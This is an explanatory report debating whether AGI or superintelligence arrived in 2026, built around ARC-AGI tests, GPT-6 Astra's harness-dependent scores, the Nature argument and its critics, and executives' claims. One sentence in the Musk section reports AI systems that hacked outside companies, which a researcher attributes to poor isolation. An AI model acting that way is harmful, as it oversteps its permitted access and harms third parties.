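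Because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero, he replaces every zero with one in a million. This arbitrary choice raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 16%, and one in a thousand would have raised it to about 30%. His combined score depends less on this choice, since it would still be around 22% with a true zero. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test on which two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the share of puzzles a model solves and an average over ten abilities measure different things.

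Human examples help show which average better fits the idea of generality. A blind lawyer would score zero for vision, which would make her geometric mean zero, yet she clearly has general intelligence. Henry Molaison, an American who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on an intelligence test. The geometric mean is too harsh as a definition. But the arithmetic mean would hide the fact that Molaison could not have done most jobs, however good his other scores were.

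Neither formula identifies which abilities are indispensable, because that depends on the definition of AGI. If an AGI must be able to learn, as Goertzel and Legg meant the term, some form of lasting memory seems to be a requirement that no mathematics score should offset. Hendrycks and colleagues nearly concede this when they warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

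### Chollet's definition and the first two ARC tests

All these averages measure what a system can do, not how it gained that ability. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on a fixed set of tests can't establish generality, since the term originally referred to coping with new situations. In 2019, François Chollet, a French software engineer then at Google, had used this idea to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had.

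Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. If two chess players are equally strong, but one needed a hundred games to reach that level and the other needed millions, the first is more intelligent by his definition, even though any test of chess would rate them equal. A developer with enough data and computation can train a system to do almost any single task well, so Chollet wanted to test systems on tasks that nobody could prepare for.

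His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. In one puzzle, the grids contain loops of green squares, and the change fills the space inside each closed loop with yellow. Most people see the rule quickly. Finding it takes only basic notions of objects, counting and shape, which Chollet assumed every solver would have.

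GPT-3 solved none of these puzzles, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. That December, a test version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, reached 87.5% using a very large amount of computation. OpenAI had trained it on most of the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed, but this makes the result harder to interpret as a measure of learning from scratch.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning is specific to that puzzle. In one, a key matches each colour to a number of holes, and the solver has to colour other shapes according to how many holes they have. At least two human testers solved each puzzle within two attempts, while o3 solved about 3% of them.

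| Test | Format | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles with one main rule | GPT-3: 0% | o3 test version: 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Grid puzzles with several interacting rules | o3: about 3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

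The first test held out for about five years and the third for about six months.

### Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. In one, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols, and in another, the controls lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured parts. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The score depends partly on how many actions this takes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play first, and people can solve every game. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

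Astra got two very different scores in September because the two test harnesses retained different information. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings.

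| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting and cost less at each one. This suggests that under the Standard harness it mostly lacked memory of the game rather than time to think.

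*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) seems to give too much credit to the harness, the software around Astra. OpenAI estimates that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%, would have scored about 30% with the harness used for Astra. The estimate is quoted in a forum comment by intenex and is OpenAI's own, so it deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, better memory helps any model a great deal, but Astra is still far ahead of its predecessor when both use the same harness.

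Which harness is better depends on the comparison. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that a person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what they have just tried. The adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning, is therefore arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Live Science reports that critics object to the adapter being proprietary software. ARC Prize has documented both methods in its public code, although even the testers cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

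By Chollet's criterion, the most impressive result is how little practice Astra needed. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

But counting actions leaves out most of the knowledge and practice Astra brought to the games. Under Chollet's definition, skill is judged relative to that background. Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and possibly on many similar puzzles. People also bring years of experience and evolved abilities, but nobody has a common unit for comparing their background with Astra's. People still use far less energy, though. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a brain would use for one game would cost less than a tenth of a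 cent, while Astra's best run through the whole set cost nearly $19,000.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, and said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's games cover a narrow range of skills and, unlike most problems outside a game, have fixed rules and definite goals. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, says in Information Age that he thinks the test measures only one part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

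ARC Prize is planning another test, perhaps on open-ended invention, but the series could eventually end. For each test, the designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. If they can no longer find any, the gap has closed. Models caught up on the third test so quickly that this outcome is easier to imagine than it was in 2019, at least for tasks on a screen.

### Google DeepMind's levels

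*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separately rates how well a system performs compared with people and how broad its abilities are, instead of setting a single threshold for general intelligence.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
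| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

A general system reaches a level if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks don't count. Another scale describes how independently people let the system act, from a tool to a full agent. This scale is separate because a company may choose to supervise even a very capable system closely.

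The levels describe progress better than a yes-or-no definition, and they explain how AlphaFold can be superhuman without being close to AGI. But they are hard to apply because most benchmarks don't show where a model would rank among skilled people. Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step workflows. Converting either score into a level would require knowing what percentage of skilled office workers would score lower.

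Judging by evidence from autumn 2026, the best models are probably at Expert level or above in mathematics and much of programming. METR's November tests suggest a much lower level on some tasks that require judgement. A system could therefore count as an almost-Competent, Competent or Expert AGI, depending on which tasks make up "most". The consultancy Forrester calls Astra "competent", but by its own criteria of learning, collaboration and building tools. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Forrester's analysts concede that the learning lasts only for a session and that collaboration is still unreliable.

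### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September 2026 the AGI Society compared Astra against tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed since 1950. According to Diario TI, it concluded that the published evidence did not yet support calling Astra an AGI. The comparison separates direct tests of Astra from earlier models' results, estimates, and abilities for which the society found no comparable test. This avoids counting untried tests as failures or crediting Astra with other systems' work. For example, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

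The society relied on earlier GPT models for its entries on Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test. The other verdicts below are interpretations of the results so far.

| Test | Requirement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Pass as a person in written conversation | Met in a five-minute version by GPT-4.5 |
| Lovelace test | Create something the system's designers can't account for | Arguably met by earlier models |
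| ARC-AGI-3 | Master unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | Met with the Provider Adapter, unmet with the Standard harness |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Score 100% across ten abilities | Unmet by GPT-5 |
| Employment test | Do the jobs that people ordinarily do | Unmet, above all for manual jobs |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | Untried by Astra, which has no body |
| Robot student test | Take a university degree as a student would | Untried in full |
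| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten | Unmet |

The tests that AI has passed show less than their inventors hoped. The Turing test was long a strong indicator of AGI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* In a 2025 study, people chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. But it did this well only when the researchers told it to play a particular character, and five minutes is not long enough to find out whether someone can learn a job. The Lovelace test requires a result that the designers can't explain. That was hard for hand-written programs, but nobody can fully explain why a large neural network writes one sentence instead of another.

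### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks for a bet at the end of 2024. Brundage bet that AI would manage at least eight by the end of 2027. In abbreviated form, the tasks are to:

1. follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it accurately;
2. read a new novel and answer questions about the characters' motives;
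3. write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or for a user who isn't an expert;
7. write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize;
8. write screenplays worthy of an Oscar;
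9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The seventh, eighth and ninth must happen with little or no human involvement.

The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing, around the time of Astra's release, that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The last task now looks the closest to being achieved. AI has translated the Navier–Stokes proof and many of OpenAI's other results into Lean, although "any proof" is a demanding standard. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video-game task, but those games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

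Biographies and legal briefs must not contain invented facts. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding fabrication in the Hendrycks test. Live Science quotes a research head at Harvey, a legal software company, who praises Astra for spotting unsupported assumptions. His comment was part of OpenAI's own announcement and didn't include an error rate.

In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus said he would be surprised if Astra managed even five of the items on the list. He accused enthusiasts of committing a fallacy of composition by mistaking excellence at one part of thinking for excellence at all of it. He argues that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check the answers and produce unlimited practice problems. His argument fits the evidence that models do worse on tasks without automatic scoring. It applies less well to ARC-AGI-3, where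 a computer still kept score but Astra had to discover the goal of each game.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and points out that Marcus also helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which sets its bar at a well-educated adult. The objection is sound when applied to the pass mark of eight tasks out of ten. Hardly anyone could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, and a system that can do none of these three tasks would fail even if it completed the other seven. However, Marcus and Brundage offered eight successes as strong evidence of generality, which leaves open the possibility that a system with fewer is general too.

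## Has artificial general intelligence already arrived?

Most of the tests in the AGI Society's comparison were still unmet or untried in late 2026, but some people had been arguing for years that AI was already generally intelligent. Peter Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, wrote in 2023 that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI. Stephen Downes, who writes about online education, saw merit in their case but thought they had answered only one good objection, doubt about how to measure AGI.

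In February 2026, seven months before Astra came out, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) published a comment in *Nature* titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and their answer was a plain yes. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin a computer scientist, Leon Bergen a linguist, and David Danks works on both philosophy and data science.

### The argument from behaviour

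Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. General intelligence takes breadth (abilities in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). It has no exact threshold, but there are clear cases. People have it and a pocket calculator doesn't.
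2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of thinking or superhuman ability.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
4. The same behaviour should count for as much when it comes from a machine.
5. Leading language models give stronger evidence of this kind than we ask of individual people.

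If all five are true, the leading models already have general intelligence. In an article by Erika Johnson for the University of California San Diego, Chen states the conclusion conditionally, saying that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too". Someone who thinks even people lack general intelligence could therefore accept the argument and still deny that AI has it.

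In the second step, Chen and colleagues set the standard a machine must meet. They point out that people make mistakes even in their own specialities, and that nobody masters every subject. An octopus can control each of its eight arms independently, but people's inability to do so doesn't make anyone doubt human intelligence. Chen and colleagues think that critics often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, and so expect more of a machine than of a human colleague.

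For the fifth step, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, as Johnson describes. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The best-known result at this level is GPT-4.5's success in a five-minute version of the test, which is weak evidence for general intelligence. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues claim only that the models of early 2026 reach the first two tiers, and argue that general intelligence can't require the third because hardly any person reaches it.

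The evidence has grown stronger since they wrote. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would arguably put Claude in the third tier for mathematics, although an expert steered it. But new results of this kind support only the fifth step, and most critics also reject one of the other four.

### Replies to the standard objections

The comment answers ten objections in a few sentences each. Some of the answers are better than others.

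The "stochastic parrot" objection is that language models only recombine patterns from their training text, which implies that they will fail on truly new problems. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, an early 2026 thread on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one reader argued that models can interpolate, or fill gaps between their training examples, but cannot extrapolate beyond them. He saw no reason to expect original proofs. Another reader replied that the distinction is difficult to apply, because inputs have so many dimensions that almost every new one lies outside the training examples. The mathematical results of the following autumn make the first reader's position very hard to hold.

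Critics also say that AI systems lack a model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. On this view, a system has some model of the world if it can predict that a glass bottle will probably break when dropped on concrete but not on a mattress. Such prediction is a fair test of useful knowledge, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks understanding requires more than correct prediction.

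On agency, Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as conceding that present models do not form independent goals. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked but could still count as intelligent. Will Conner, a reader of the site, thought this argument was hasty. He suggested that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. The oracle example shows that something can be intelligent without being autonomous, but not that it can be *generally* intelligent without autonomy. The oracle would also fail OpenAI's charter definition, which requires autonomy.

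Chen and colleagues' reply on embodiment has a similar gap. They argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked sensibly by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Conner answers that Hawking did have a body, and that a body matters because it lets a mind act and learn from the results. This objection is stronger against a 2023 chatbot than against an agent, which can act and see what happens. Another reader, Daniel Story, noticed a more awkward problem. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks people can do, but call it anthropocentric bias when critics bring up tasks that involve movement. They could answer that moving one's limbs isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" in their definition leaves room for exceptions.

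Models sometimes invent facts, which developers call hallucination. Chen and colleagues say this is becoming rarer and that people also confidently assert false memories. This comparison leaves out how predictable the errors are. A reader of Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can usually say which parts of an answer lie outside her expertise, and that her mistakes will tend to be in those parts. If a model's errors are less predictable, it may be harder to use safely than a person who makes more errors.

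The most revealing disagreement is about whether "intelligence" refers to an ability or to the speed of acquiring it. Both sides accept that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner would be more intelligent.

### Does good performance show general intelligence?

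Some published replies reject inferring intelligence from behaviour. Quattrociocchi, Gary Marcus and their colleagues dispute the fifth premise because they think benchmark success isn't the right sort of evidence, and the third because they think behaviour alone reveals too little about how a system works.

They illustrate this with a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason abstractly. Different processes can produce the same correct answer, and the differences may show only when conditions change.

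A more recent study, by some of the same researchers, compared how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence about a source was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently even if the prompt flagged the uncertainty.

The pigeon result does little to weaken the *Nature* argument, because the pigeons had one skill and Chen and colleagues rest their case on breadth. The more skills a system shows, the less plausible it is that a separate trick explains each one. The news study is a stronger objection. Ignoring a warning that the evidence is weak is a fault in any mind, so Chen and colleagues can't answer the study by saying that general intelligence need not work like a human mind. But the study would show only that models have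 a serious weakness. Many intelligent people are overconfident too, and if the second premise is right, such a weakness is compatible with general intelligence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen's group of weakening the original definition of AGI, which they say included the self-directed pursuit of goals. But Goertzel admitted that the term was not fully well defined. The critics' argument about mathematics has become less convincing. They dismissed AI solutions to Paul Erdős's problems as quick recombination of existing techniques and noted that some of the problems were obscure rather than deep, but neither description fits the Riemann hypothesis well.

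### Are people and machines comparable black boxes?

In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) of the University of Florence disputes the fourth premise, that the same behaviour should count equally for people and machines. He argues that Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes that can be judged only by their outputs, even though engineers built the language models and know that they operate by predicting text. He thinks that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without invoking intelligence, and that no such alternative explanation exists for people.

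Researchers know how they trained these models, but Bergen, one of the four authors, says they lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Saying that a model predicts the next word explains little about how it produces a correct proof, just as saying that humans evolved to reproduce explains little about how a mathematician finds one. Researchers have worked out a few of the internal mechanisms, but most of what a large model does remains unexplained. One known mechanism, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it.

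Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but that showing a system has it would require behaviour that the system's known mechanism can't fully explain. It is hard to see how any machine could meet this condition. A computer's mechanism explains everything it does, and the same is presumably true of a brain. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained human thought.

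The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the point in the Daily Nous thread. He argues that a giant table listing a sensible reply to every possible conversation would behave perfectly but have no intelligence, so intelligence cannot consist in behaviour. He accepts that behaviour is evidence of intelligence, but says its weight depends on what else we know. For example, a quick glance is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, but it would not be if we knew that many people had been making convincing imitations.

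Such a table is impossible to build. There are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible 100-word conversations using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, but only about 10^80 atoms in the visible universe. GPT-3 had fewer than 10^12 weights, so it must produce most of its replies in some other way. Maudlin knows about the size problem but considers it irrelevant because his point is conceptual. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good outputs without being so large. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

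His fruit comparison still holds. Language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so fluent, human-sounding text from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same text from a person. It makes sense to look for evidence that imitation would not easily produce, just as one might cut open a suspicious apple. Success at unfamiliar games or unsolved problems is much better evidence than passing the Turing test. Chen and colleagues can accept this correction to their fourth premise because their expert tier already includes some such evidence.

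### Real intelligence or a simulation?

No amount of such evidence would persuade Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he disputes the definition in the first premise and the inference from behaviour in the third.

Feser thinks the definition is circular, because "cognitive tasks" usually means tasks that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad. Defining intelligence by performance doesn't distinguish it from mimicry, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal doesn't distinguish it from pyrite. In his view, the essence of intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another, and skill at mathematics or language is only a result of intelligence.

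The charge of circularity is easy to answer by listing the tasks instead of calling them cognitive. The gold example may even help the other side. For thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic structure, people told gold from pyrite by weighing it, testing it with acid and hammering it, which flattens gold but shatters pyrite. Observable behaviour was good evidence of what the material was, provided the tests were demanding enough.

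Feser's deeper objection is that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning. John Searle made this argument famous in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese notes by following a rulebook. His replies convince people outside that he knows Chinese, but he understands none of them. Feser compares AI to stage magic. However good a trick is, we know it isn't real magic because we know what kind of method the performer uses.

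A neuron, however, also responds only to the physical properties of the signals that reach it. If the argument is right, either brains don't understand anything or people understand through something besides their neurons. Feser accepts the second option because he holds that the intellect is immaterial. His objection is consistent, but it should persuade only those who also believe the intellect is immaterial. One of his readers asks how children learn what words mean if they can learn only from sounds and other physical events.

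Another reader asks whether Feser's argument implies that there is anything a computer will never do. If it does, we can watch whether computers ever do it. If it doesn't, a machine could in principle take over every job and every laboratory without being intelligent in his sense, and his objection would have no bearing on forecasts of whether that will happen.

### A badly posed question?

Other critics think there is no good answer to the question in the comment's title. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the comment, objects that human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have reached it in one sense and not in another. It also criticizes Chen and colleagues for treating general intelligence and AGI as if they were the same. Many people associate AGI with the androids of science fiction, so a claim that philosophers would consider modest may sound sensational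 in a headline.

A reader of Leiter Reports borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that the things we call games have no single feature in common. Suppose aliens arrive whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. We could argue forever about whether this is a game, because nobody had to decide such cases when the word came into use. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney making much the same point, that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing".

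This objection challenges the first premise. Chen and colleagues can partly answer it, because a word without exact boundaries can still have clear cases. But they then have to show that language models are a clear case, and the models' uneven abilities make them look more like a borderline one. A person who can win a mathematics olympiad can nearly always remember yesterday's conversation, so using a single word for both abilities causes little trouble. It causes more trouble with models, because a model can have one of these abilities and entirely lack the other.

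Participants in *AGI is Here*, an online forum discussion, disagree about whether the question has a yes-or-no answer. One replies "mu", a Zen term for rejecting a question. Another insists that it does, and that an AI system is narrow if there is any computer task that a typical person can do and the system can't. This test is clear, but a single odd failure would disqualify a system, and few people would accept such a test for humans.

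Another reader of Leiter Reports asks what "it" refers to in the question "Is it intelligent?" It could be the model's weights, a single conversation or the company's whole service. The choice can change the answer, for example, to whether "it" has a lasting memory.

### Brockman, Huang and Musk

The business leaders who announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived did not rely on the *Nature* argument. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented Astra to journalists on 3 September and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". In April he had still been predicting AGI, telling Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI".

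Journalists reported the September claim with different degrees of confidence. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) treats it as a declaration, while *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) says this could be the moment. Brockman's words allow both readings. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there", but also as saying it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim.

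Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" instead of using the definition in his own company's charter, according to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Ekonomist's *Yeni modeli Astra’yı duyurdu*, a Turkish report that draws on The Guardian, says he gave as grounds the century-old mathematics problems that AI had solved and its practical uses. He also said that Astra can do everything a person can do with a computer. This is the closest he came to a definition, but it is too strong if he meant it literally, since Astra failed more than a quarter of the tasks on one test of computer use.

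OpenAI sells access to Astra, so it benefits if customers think the model is historic. It also has less reason than before to be careful about using the term AGI. Under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, reaching AGI would have had contractual consequences, but Brockman said this was no longer so. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before, according to Information Age.

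Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived". According to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, his post said that OpenAI had trained Astra on over 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were coming. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such announcement of the year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents. Between the two announcements, he said that the term AGI doesn't matter, as TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports.

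A speaker's stake in the answer doesn't make their claim false, but it matters more when they don't define general intelligence. Readers can check each premise of the argument by Chen and colleagues, regardless of who wrote it. With Huang's post, they have to rely mostly on the judgement of someone who sells AI chips.

In November, two days after Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point after which AI improves too fast for people to predict or control. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk named no model and offered no evidence in the post, but he was replying to a comment about the proof. He had already announced the singularity that summer, when, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and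 Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he cited AI systems that had hacked outside companies and solved open mathematics problems. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thought the hacks mainly showed that people had failed to isolate the systems properly.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to popularise the idea of superintelligence, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all areas. One proof, however remarkable, can't establish that an AI meets this definition, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that AI can now make discoveries at the level of the best human specialists in at least one field.

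### The replies

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk the same day. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reprints his post. LeCun wrote that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and Musk's companies have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

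Other users replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Both replies have some merit, but LeCun's factual claim holds because the cars still serve only particular areas. His example is a good objection to the claim that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has arrived. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AGI has arrived if the definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, as the one in *Nature* does.

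Toby Walsh, the Australian AI researcher, gave Brockman a similar answer, telling Information Age he was sure that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right. But Chen and colleagues would say that a few such failures don't matter, just as it doesn't matter that people can't do what an octopus does. To refute them, Walsh would need to show that the failures are numerous or involve something essential.

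Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, who works on AI evaluation, rejects Brockman's claim for a different reason. She thinks no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. Her objection applies equally to confident claims that Astra is *not* AGI.

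Marcus complained in August that none of the executives who announced the singularity had defined it, according to The Week. Marcus, by contrast, has said what would change his mind, in a list of ten tasks he agreed on with Miles Brundage. The table compares the main speakers.

| Speaker | Claim in 2026 | Definition or test offered | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | General intelligence is here | Almost all cognitive tasks a person can do | Academic |
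| Brockman | We are in the "AGI era" | None formal; any task a person can do with a computer | OpenAI sells Astra |
| Huang | AGI has arrived | None | Nvidia sells the chips |
| Musk | Superintelligence has arrived | None | Runs companies that sell AI and cars with driving software |
| LeCun | It hasn't | None, but cites driving and robots | Founded a company that pursues a rival approach |
| Marcus | AGI hasn't arrived | Robust performance on new problems; ten tasks | Long-standing critic with a bet on the outcome |

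### Words and facts

Much of the argument between Musk and LeCun is about the definition of superintelligence rather than the facts. Both know that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and that no car can drive itself everywhere. If they agreed on whether superintelligence has to include driving, they would have little left to argue about in this exchange. The disputes between Chen and Chollet over how fast a system has to learn, and between Chen and Story over whether movement counts, are also largely about definitions.

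Feser and Chen could agree on which tasks a model can do and still disagree about whether it understands anything. This disagreement is real, but no benchmark will settle it.

Other disputes are empirical. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models become unreliable when a problem differs modestly from familiar ones, while Chen and colleagues think the models' competence is flexible. Researchers can test this by modestly changing familiar problems. They can also measure whether a model's confidence falls when the evidence is weak.

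Brian Leiter, a philosopher and law professor, says that language models decide legal cases more like students than like judges. He thinks this is because models learn from written opinions, while judges often decide partly for reasons they never write down. If he is right, comparing models with real judges should reveal the gap, and training on more opinions won't close it.

Memory may be the most important factual issue. According to The Week, Bostrom says that working with current AI is like working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Chen and colleagues could accept this and keep their conclusion, as the case of Henry Molaison suggests. But it would be much harder to argue that such a system meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because a lot of economically valuable work depends on what someone learned on the job last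 month.

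## What do current systems still lack, and can present methods supply it?

The gap AI researchers now name most often is that current systems can't learn from experience, much like Bostrom's recruit, who is always on the first day of the job. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's work on its Gemini models, says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but he thinks they still lack this ability, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", and Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes him giving continual learning and better memory as examples.

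A few years ago, most lists of what AI systems lacked included common sense and original mathematics. The results of 2026 make it hard to justify keeping either there. Five gaps remain, although one is much narrower than it was.

### Learning on the job

Language models mostly can't retain what they learn while working, because developers freeze the weights when training ends. A new employee who finds out on Monday that the sales database stores prices in cents will still know it on Friday. A model holds such a fact only in its context, the text it can see while it works, and loses it after the session unless other software saves it.

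Developers could keep training the model, but a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on new examples can damage what it learned from earlier ones. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989, and nobody has fully solved it. Millions of customers also share one set of weights, so one customer's secrets or mistakes could reach the others, and a company would have to repeat its safety tests after every change.

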